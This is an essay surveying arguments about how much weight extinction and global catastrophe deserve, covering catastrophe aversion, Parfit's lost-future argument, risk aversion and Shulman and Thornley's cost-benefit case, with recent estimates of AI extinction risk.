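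The conflict between fairness and catastrophe avoidance depends on the assumption that people's risks are independent. In situation B, both people have a 0.5 risk of death, but they can't both die because a single coin flip decides which of them does. Bernard and colleagues showed that the two aims can be compatible when people's fates are linked in suitable ways.

But a planner often doesn't know how people's fates are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough resources to fully protect two of them. If the planner protects two, exactly one building will collapse. If the planner divides the resources equally, each building has a 1/3 chance of collapse. Depending on the soil and the fault, exactly one may still fall, or there may be a 1/3 chance that all three will. Blanchet and colleagues prove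 that, in Keeney's setting, making the risks more equal always makes the distribution of the total more ambiguous. A planner who equalizes the risks without knowing how they are linked may therefore get something like B or something like A.

If an extinction kills everyone, everyone has the same outcome, and everyone also faces the same risk if nobody has a better chance of escaping. Unfairness therefore can't be the reason to give those deaths extra weight.

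### What a premium costs in lives

The options in each choice so far have had the same expected deaths, so the planner's preference has not led to more deaths on average. But a planner who gives extra weight to concentrated deaths must sometimes accept more expected deaths to avoid the risk of many deaths at once.

Suppose a planner with γ = 1.2 can eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance that a million people die. At this exponent, a million deaths together count for as much as 15.8 million separate ones. Multiplying by the probability gives about 15,800, which is also the weight of a certain loss of 3,162 people together. The planner would therefore let up to 3,162 people die to remove a risk that would kill 1,000 on average. The limit is about 1,870 at γ = 1.1 and about 6,460 at γ = 1.37, which is roughly the value needed to rank the Kaprun fire above that year's road deaths.

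To compare the other views, suppose the million people are the entire population of an island. The figures below are the largest numbers of certain deaths each planner would accept to remove the risk to the island. Where a transformation is needed, I use the square root.

| Planner | Victims chosen by lot | Victims known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or ex post prioritarian | 1,000 | 1,000 |
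| Ex ante prioritarian | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | 500 | 500 |
| Catastrophe averse, γ = 1.2 | 3,162 | 3,162 |

### The objection from people's own prospects

Suppose that removing the risk to the island would mean the deaths of 3,000 of its million people, chosen by lot. The lottery would raise each islander's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A planner with γ = 1.2 would hold it, but if the islanders care only about their own survival, all of them would object.

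The planner has violated the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is better than another if it gives everyone better prospects. Real islanders would also care about their families and the survival of their community. Adler shows how to include such concerns, which he discusses under the name interdependent fates. If Darsh would be healthier while Mario is alive, an analyst can estimate the probability of each combination of their lifespans and adjust Darsh's expected well-being accordingly. If the islanders dread the end of their community enough, the lottery might improve their prospects as they see them, and the Pareto principle would then favor it without any premium. The objection applies to extra weight beyond anything the people at risk care about.

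Fleurbaey and Adler both reject the principle in its full form, so it can't be taken for granted. In Adler's example, a coin toss will give either Lillian or Maya a well-being of 70 and the other 30, so each expects 50. The alternative gives each of them slightly less, say 49. Both women would do better in expectation with the toss, but they can agree on it only because neither knows who will lose. The planner knows that, however the coin lands, one will end up at 30 and the other at 70, and a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being considers that worse than 49 each.

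Fleurbaey designed his criterion to treat these cases differently from cases of shared risk. When the final distribution of well-being is known in advance, as it is for Lillian and Maya, the criterion works like an ex post one. When the risk creates no inequality, it works like an ex ante one and respects people's own prospects. In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Luc Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) later found that there are more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together when only life and death are at stake than when well-being can take any value.

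These replies give little support to someone who wants a premium. The planner for Lillian and Maya is sure that the alternative will turn out better, but the planner for the island is not, because 999 times out of 1,000 the island would have been safe and 3,000 people will have died for nothing. Fleurbaey's criterion lets a planner overrule people's prospects for the sake of equality. But a disaster that kills everyone creates no inequality, so the lottery is wrong by his criterion.

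Adler points out that catastrophe-averse prioritarianism violates the Pareto principle even when everyone is in the same position. Suppose all the islanders will have a well-being of 49, or else a coin toss will give them all 100 or all 0, and that these numbers already reflect each person's own attitude to risk. Everyone prefers the toss, but a sufficiently catastrophe-averse planner would refuse it, being more cautious on the islanders' behalf than any of them are for themselves. (Risk aversion about the total value of humanity's future has a similar structure, but it concerns more than the people now at risk.)

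### The objection from people who are not affected

The separability principle holds that people whom a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to which option is better. The γ formula violates this principle. A planner with γ = 1.2 prefers 55 certain deaths to a 50% chance of 100 deaths, because the certain deaths count for about 123 separate deaths and the gamble for about 126. If 1,000 other people will die whatever the planner does, and their deaths are added to the toll in every outcome, the certain deaths count for about 4,245 and the gamble for about 4,222. The planner now prefers the gamble, even though the choice doesn't affect the 1,000 added people.

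The planner could leave the 1,000 out of the calculation, but would then need a rule for deciding which deaths to count together. Suppose there are a thousand independent risks like the one to the island, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a different million people. A planner who considers them one at a time will accept up to 3,162 deaths for each, or about 3.2 million altogether, but the formula allows at most about 1.1 million if the planner considers them together. If the total also includes the tens of millions of people who die every year anyway, hardly any premium remains for a disaster that kills a thousand.

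Fleurbaey's criterion faces the same objection. In one of Adler's examples, four policies affect Charles and Deb but not Ernie. The criterion favors one way of treating Charles and Deb when Ernie is well off and the other when he is badly off. Since the ranking depends on the well-being of everyone who has ever lived, even the long dead could affect it. An egalitarian can answer that nobody can judge how unequal an outcome is without knowing how everyone fares. A defender of the premium could similarly say that the size of a catastrophe depends on everyone who dies in it. But the defender would still have to say where one catastrophe ends and another begins, because the formula's result depends on it.

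Some functions avoid the problem. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, found that Fleurbaey's criterion can ignore the well-being of the dead only if it uses a utilitarian function or one with a special multiplicative form. Bommier and Zuber's function is also multiplicative, so someone whose well-being is fixed contributes the same factor to every option and doesn't change the ranking. A defender of a premium can therefore satisfy separability, but a positive ε makes the function favor inequality. At ε = 0.5, two people with a well-being of 0.5 each score 0.875, while one with 1 and one with 0 score 1, so the planner would prefer one full life and one death to two lives of half the value.

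Adler thinks that failures of separability are irrational. He relies on the maxim "act as you know your fully informed adviser would recommend". The adviser shares the planner's values but also knows whether the gamble, an even chance of 100 deaths, will kill anyone. The adviser recommends the gamble if it won't, and accepting the 55 deaths if it will. This advice is the same whether or not 1,000 other people are dying, so a planner who switches options because of those other deaths knows that the adviser would disagree with one of the two choices.

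This argument is weaker than it appears. The planner doesn't know which choice is the mistaken one, and someone who faces only one of the choices never acts against advice they know they would receive. Adler also admits that his argument assumes causal decision theory, on which the relevant facts about the world don't depend on what one chooses. The argument still shows that the planner's reasons in the two cases are hard to combine. Adler favors ex post prioritarianism, which satisfies separability and gives deaths no extra weight for happening together.

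### How strong the case against the premium is

No theorem rules out giving extra weight to deaths that happen together. A planner who maximizes the expected value of a concave function of total well-being is consistent, and will never choose a policy whose every possible outcome is worse than every outcome of another. The objections show what else such a planner must accept, but people can dispute how serious each of these implications is. Someone who thinks that losing a million people at once is terrible in a way that a million separate deaths are not could accept them all.

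But they would need considerable confidence in that judgment. The most widely used welfare functions are neutral, concern for equal outcomes favors a discount, and the surveys do not show that most people share the judgment. Many of the cases that make it attractive also involve harms to survivors. In the island lottery, which removes those harms, the judgment favors a policy that makes every islander more likely to die.

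A much weaker form of catastrophe aversion avoids that result. Bovens allows an analyst to rank concerns, so that avoiding catastrophe only breaks ties between policies that are equally good on some prior concern. If the prior concern is to minimize expected deaths, a planner who breaks ties this way would choose B over A but would never hold the lottery. Because the tie-breaker applies only when expected deaths are equal, it never increases expected deaths, but it also can't justify spending more to prevent an extinction than to prevent the same number of expected deaths on the roads.

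## The case from the future that extinction would prevent

A planner who gives no extra weight to deaths that happen all at once can still think extinction would be far worse than an equal number of road deaths, because extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, and Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that later survey research found that they do. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

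The number of deaths can't explain his answer. With eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion and the total war only 80 million more. A premium for concentration doesn't explain it either. Under the γ formula, the difference between the wars is the greater one only if γ is above about 69, compared with about 1.37 in the Kaprun example. (Bommier and Zuber's function can reproduce Parfit's ranking, because it gives almost all the weight to the last survivors. But it would do so even if nobody were ever going to be born again.)

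Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuilt, their descendants could have nearly all of that time. Parfit thought two groups should agree with him. Utilitarians would regret losing most of the happiness that humans could ever have. Other people care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". The greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

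The comparison assumes that the survivors do recover. If they never did, the 99 percent war would already have destroyed most of the future.

### The premises

The usual form of the lost-future argument has four premises:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, its future could be very long and include a vast number of people.
2. Those people's lives would be good on the whole.
3. An outcome is better if it contains more good lives.
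4. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while most other disasters would not.

It follows that extinction would be far worse than most other disasters. To reach a conclusion about spending, advocates usually add that the value of reducing a risk is the reduction in its probability multiplied by what is at stake.

None of these premises requires people to die together, or even to die early. If births stopped everywhere and everyone now alive died separately of old age, the premises would still hold and the loss would be almost the same. Someone who thinks 155 deaths in a tunnel are no worse than 155 deaths on the roads can therefore accept the whole argument.

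The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known estimate of the loss in 2013, which Thorstad (2023) quotes and criticizes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He called the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. On this estimate, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. Carl Sagan's estimate, which Torres cites, was 500 trillion people over the next ten million years. That is a twentieth of Bostrom's figure but more than 60,000 times the number of people alive now.

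Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that far-future effects matter most when comparing the best things people can do today. For example, they estimated that the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents for each life it could be expected to save, nearly all of them future lives. Thorstad compares this with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life by distributing malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill think the difference is so large that even people who reject consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters, should prioritize the far future.

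Toby Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts more weight on the present. He estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to avoid it. He thinks this dangerous period can last only a few centuries, because humanity will either make itself safe or fail to survive.

All these figures assume that the future would be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Ord describes his own hopes as "potential, not prophecy", and that Parfit wrote in 2011 only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May thinks human extinction might be desirable because humans cause so much animal suffering. People might also mistreat digital minds,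 which would be easy to copy in enormous numbers. On the total view, enough suffering would make the future worse than no future, and the large populations behind these figures would then count in favor of extinction.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has described extinction as the worst outcome that could realistically happen. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, worries that this view would make extinction bad even when human survival makes life much worse for many people. The lost-future argument needs only a weaker claim, that the expected value of the future is positive and large.

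### Versions that do not rely on adding more lives

Many people doubt that adding happy people makes the world better but still think that extinction would be a great loss beyond the deaths it would cause. They can defend this view by appealing to humanity's continuation, its present projects or its past.

Johann Frick, drawing on work by G. A. Cohen, argues that people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, and that humanity is one of them. Someone can want to preserve an old cathedral without thinking that the world needs more cathedrals. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that a future with 10¹⁶ people is better than one with a tenth as many. But this argument provides no figure for the value of spending money to prevent extinction that could be compared with the lives the same money could save today.

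What counts as humanity also matters. Mogensen notes that people who want to conserve humanity would probably not accept descendants who had become radically alien. Torres adds that many of the strongest campaigners against extinction would welcome the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by digital successors. Someone who wants to conserve humanity could see that replacement as the loss to avoid, however well the successors lived.

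In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler examines how much people's lives depend on those who will come after them. He discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but people lose interest in many ordinary activities because no one will follow them. Scheffler contrasts their despair with most people's calm about the fact that everyone now alive will be dead before long. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

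Hiller (2023) argues in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that this conclusion doesn't follow. The people in the novel face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, so their despair cannot show which matters more. Hiller compares them to a traveler crossing a desert with apples and oranges but no water. The traveler can lose the apples and survive on the oranges, but will die if the oranges are then lost too. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because the apples would have seemed essential if the oranges had been lost first.

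Hiller's objection defeats the comparison with people's own survival, but the lost-future argument doesn't depend on it. It's enough if people who already expect to die would find the end of all later generations a great additional loss. Even for this claim, the novel is weaker evidence than it seems, because its characters also hoard goods for an old age in which no younger people will look after them. Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler, argued that people who knew they were the last generation could still find their lives worthwhile.

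A third approach appeals to the past. In *The Precipice*, Ord takes up Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, in which the living have a duty to pass on what they inherited. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend a more specific duty to people who made great sacrifices, beyond anything morality required, because they reasonably thought this would allow others to achieve a greater good. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that failing to promote that good wrongs these people, and that letting humanity go extinct would be such a failure.

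Elizabeth Finneron-Burns questions an earlier version of this argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She finds it unclear what it takes to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. If soldiers died for their country's freedom, for example, one might think every free generation since has already made their deaths worthwhile. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If the argument does need that assumption, it is less independent of the usual argument than it looks.

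In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also support prolonging it, but he expects them eventually to favor ending it. On his view, near-term extinction would be a serious loss, but it doesn't follow that every extra million years would be worth having.

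### If only the deaths count

Torres distinguishes between Going Extinct, the process by which the last people die, and Being Extinct, the situation afterwards. Two people could agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, but for different reasons. One might object only to the suffering and to eight billion people losing the rest of their lives, while the other might also object that future people would never exist. For the first person, the pandemic would get worse with each death and stop getting worse after the last, whereas for someone who agrees with Parfit, it would get much worse at the last death.

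People usually defend the first position by saying that nobody is harmed by never existing. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson expressed a similar idea by saying that we are in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If this view is correct, the third premise is false.

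Parfit's main reply uses what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government can either conserve natural resources or use them up. Its choice will affect how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Their lives will be worth living either way, but much better if the government conserves. Most people think using up the resources is the worse choice, even though it is not worse for any of the future people, because those it leaves badly off would not otherwise have existed.

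Defenders of the person-affecting view can respond in two ways. On a narrow version of the view, creating the less happy people is permissible. On a wide version, anyone who is going to create people must create the happier ones, although creating nobody is also permissible. The wide version has a problem when the choices come one after another. If a couple may have a less happy child this year and may also decline to have a happier one next year, they can end up with the same result that the wide version forbids when they choose between the two children at once. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley, 2024) argues that every person-affecting view has unacceptable implications in one or the other of two such cases, and suggests that governments should therefore do more to prevent extinction.

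Neutrality also has a problem that John Broome has studied. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, have the same child with an excellent life, or have no child. If adding a happy child left the world exactly as good as before, both outcomes with the child would be as good as having no child, and so as good as each other. But the excellent life is better. Defenders can reply that worlds with and without the child are not comparable in value. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality can cancel out harms, because a change that hurts existing people and also adds new ones may no longer count as worse. Survival might not even count as better than an extinction that kills eight billion people, since survival also adds new people.

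These replies show that denying any value to new happy lives has implications that are hard to accept, but not that creating a life is worth as much as saving one. However, the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's figure would outweigh the present population unless each had a weight extremely close to zero. Even if each counted only a thousandth as much as the life of someone alive now, together they would outweigh it more than a thousand times over.

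Torres reports that Nick Beckstead, who agrees with Parfit, concluded that saving lives in rich countries should come before saving lives in poor ones, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Some people will take this conclusion as a reason to distrust the argument.

### High risk shortens the expected future

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes how large the expected future is. People who prioritize existential risk often say that the risk is very high, but if it stays high, humanity probably won't survive long enough to have 10¹⁶ descendants.

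Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century and that each century humanity survives has a value of v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to four centuries with a 20 percent risk and 999 with a 0.1 percent risk. If humanity survives the current century, it can expect 1/r centuries, counting the current one.

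With these numbers, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is worth much less. The table uses his population figure of one billion and applies the reduction to the current century only.

| Risk in each century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives gained by reducing this century's risk by one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
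| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

Thorstad also derives the more surprising result that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, however high the risk is. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2 percent risk. Halving the 20 percent risk lowers the chance of extinction this century by ten times as much, but the future it saves is, on average, only a tenth as long.

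He then tries assumptions more favorable to the argument. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. With the faster growth and a risk of only 0.2 percent, the cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 percent.

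In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that published estimates overlook this. Bostrom's calculation treats one chance in 100 million as a chance of surviving the full billion years. Humanity would have even that small a chance only if the risk stayed below about two in a million in every century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from biological weapons and accidents by 1 percent. One of their models gives a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, or to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the spending reduces the risk only in the current century. He uses $100 as a benchmark for the best work in global health.

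The natural reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that a civilization might pass through. The expected future can still be long if the risk is high now but falls afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent from then on. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent then adds about 16 centuries to the expected future, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk otherwise stays at 20 percent forever. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut adds only about 0.4 centuries, because humanity would have only about a 1 percent chance of reaching safety.

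Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that the risk will fall so far so soon. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply, argues that he relies too much on a constant rate. Asteroids and nuclear weapons remain a threat for as long as people are exposed to them, but superintelligent AI may be dangerous mainly while people are first developing it. If humanity survives that period, the danger may not return, and a benign superintelligence might even protect humanity from other threats. The reply suggests an admittedly subjective 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

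Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the expected length of humanity's future. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will fall to one in 100,000 after this century. If humanity survives this century, this person should expect about 5,000 more centuries, almost all of them from the less likely possibility. Thorstad's calculations therefore do not refute the lost-future argument for people who are unsure about future risk, but they do show that its strength depends on how likely lasting safety is. They also show that high estimates of present danger can't establish that likelihood.

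### Aversion to risk in total value

The argument also assumes that a planner should maximize expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) questions this assumption while granting that the future is more likely to be wonderful than terrible. He considers four possibilities. A long, happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and contains 10¹⁹ years of extremely good life. A long, miserable future is a hundred times less likely and as bad as the happy one is good. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 percent. The remaining probability goes to futures of modest value. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 then adds about a billion good years of life on average, so a planner who maximizes expected value will do it.

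Pettigrew replaces expected value with philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows people to care more about worse possibilities. An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. To calculate it, one applies a function reflecting the person's attitude to risk to both the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing better, then subtracts the second result from the first. Pettigrew's main example raises probabilities to the power 1.5. Someone with this cautious but not bizarre attitude would choose a guaranteed 36 units of something good over an even chance of 100 or nothing.

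With this function, the weight of the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while that of the miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, so the planner should not prevent it, and should even prefer a painless extinction to happen sooner. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that one of the assumptions must be wrong, but he doesn't say which conclusion they should draw.

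This attitude is easy to confuse with catastrophe aversion, because both involve disliking a spread of possible results. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* defines risk aversion as a preference against mean-preserving spreads in the value of outcomes, whereas catastrophe aversion concerns spreads in the number of deaths. If the population is fixed and only the number of survivors is uncertain, a planner who dislikes one kind of spread will usually dislike the other. But the two attitudes can lead to different choices once the future counts. A catastrophe-averse planner has an extra reason to prevent an event that kills all eight billion people at once. Pettigrew's planner, who is indifferent to how many people die together, might welcome the same event if it were painless, because it would rule out the worst future.

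Pettigrew also argues that planners who are not risk averse themselves should choose as if they were. He imagines a climber who is leading a roped group up a dangerous mountain and knows that some of the others would rather turn back. He thinks she should descend even if most of them want to continue. More generally, he thinks people whose choices could harm others should consider everyone's attitude to risk and give more weight to the cautious. Most people are risk averse, and he expects future people to be too.

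Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject this use of other people's attitudes. They think a better explanation of the climbing case is that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that the principle can break down when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will grow up to be cautious and will be either very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain to be satisfied. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the other child's attitude implies that she should have taken the gamble, so the principle makes either choice wrong.

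Mogensen (2024) raises a related problem in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. He thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk means evaluating each person's prospects by that person's own standards and then combining the results. A person who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of well-being if humanity goes extinct, so there is no complete set of prospects to evaluate. The principle therefore gives no guidance about extinction.

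In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew answered an earlier version of Mogensen's paper. He imagines a choice between giving Asa and Bea two units of well-being each and taking a gamble that gives five units to one of them and nothing to the other. Both are cautious and prefer the certain two units. But the gamble always produces a total of five instead of four, so a utilitarian must choose it whatever attitude to risk they adopt. Pettigrew accepts this. In his view, a planner only has to justify to the people affected the probabilities and the attitude to risk used in the decision, and can still aim at the greatest total. That explains how the planner can overrule what people want for themselves, but it doesn't explain whose attitudes to use when different choices would create different people. In his 2022 paper, Pettigrew suggests being cautious if every population that might exist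 would be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will hold.

Stefánsson argues that taking a longer view should often make a risk-averse planner bolder. A doctor might refuse to give one patient an even chance of losing one unit of well-being or gaining two. But if a hundred patients face the same gamble independently, the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04 percent, and even a cautious doctor should accept. This reasoning helps with ordinary policies, because a society will adopt many of them. It helps much less with Pettigrew's problem, because humanity has only one long-term future and cannot average it with others.

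Despite all these objections, a planner may be risk averse on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that she still shouldn't try to bring about extinction. Whatever her attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one than to extinction. She could work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, which would also help people and animals alive now. Attempts to cause extinction would probably involve violence, and failed attempts could make a miserable future more likely. With Pettigrew's figures and the power 1.5, preventing extinction would become worthwhile again if the miserable future were made ten times less likely.

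## The case from the people alive today

A planner who gives no extra weight to deaths that happen in a single catastrophe, and who doesn't know how much future people matter, can still count the people alive today who might die. Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They take the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

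### The risk to one person over ten years

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. No such event has happened, so they cannot use past frequencies. They rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. That leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. If the risk is constant over that time, this is about 1.85 percent per decade.

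The world's population is projected to stay below nine billion until 2035, so a global catastrophe before then would kill at least five people in every nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has a 5/9 × 1.85 = 1.03 percent chance of dying in one this decade. Some would die of something else first, which lowers the figure to about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but their figure of 41,000 road deaths a year puts it closer to eight times.

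Two of these steps are doubtful. A constant rate implies that the coming decade is as dangerous as later ones, but Shulman and Thornley admit that the worst period for AI may be further off. They also treat all of Ord's 10 percent as a risk of at least five billion deaths, though it is an estimate of existential catastrophe, which many people might survive. The difference hardly matters to someone who cares about the lost future, but an argument that counts only deaths needs the probability of that many deaths.

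### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley then suggest that the US government could develop prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and fund research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

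That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average (0.1 percent × 5/9 × 330 million, with some rounding). The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, within a range that starts at about $7 million. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the full cost at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years and discounts at 7 percent a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, belong to Americans already alive in 2025. With the inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

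Most of these inputs are cautious, but the 0.1 percentage point figure is a judgment with no data behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, if we imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Their argument for pandemics is better because it uses a historical record, and there is no similar record for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

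AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, while biological threats account for nearly $300 billion. On the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI passes the test if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. So the argument requires only a small reduction in risk to justify spending on AI, but it doesn't rank AI above pandemics.

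### Newer estimates of the risk from AI

The figures for AI in this calculation are old. Ord published his estimate in 2020, and Shulman and Thornley compare it with Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, when the survey's organizers repeated it in 2023, the median answer was again 5 percent for something like human extinction, or 10 percent on one version of the question.

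In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed publicly and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post caused a panic online, although prominent people had been giving similar figures for years. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger also said the danger did not come from present models. Semafor reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was "a not unreasonable estimate".

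| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Before 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or something similar | Mostly open | 5% (10% on one question) |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Open | 25% |
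| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

If the risk is constant over time, Ord's 10 percent per century is about 1 percent per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is roughly ten times as high. Hubinger's estimate is also explicitly about everyone dying, unlike several of the others.

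These estimates show that many well-informed people can't rule out a large risk, but they aren't measurements of that risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice of making up a number when the question is too complicated to answer. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who already think the risk is high are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which may explain why the 2026 survey gave a much higher figure than the surveys of AI researchers in general.

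Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on the higher risk estimates. The benefit depends on how many percentage points of risk the spending removes, so the size of the original risk matters only if a larger risk is easier to reduce.

### Whether the lost-future argument asks too much

Shulman and Thornley also argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the lost-future argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices. If reducing existential risk by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, as Bostrom's estimate implies, then at $7 million per life a government should be willing to pay $700 trillion for that reduction, which is about 25 years of American output. They suggest such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies and keep isolated colonies of people trained to rebuild civilization. To fund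 this, it might cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

Shulman and Thornley think that funding only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test would sacrifice little safety. The most effective measures against existential risk already pass it, and further measures would achieve less and less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories halve the first chance and better monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. For measures that mainly help the long-term future, such as refuges, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what citizens are willing to pay out of moral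 concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

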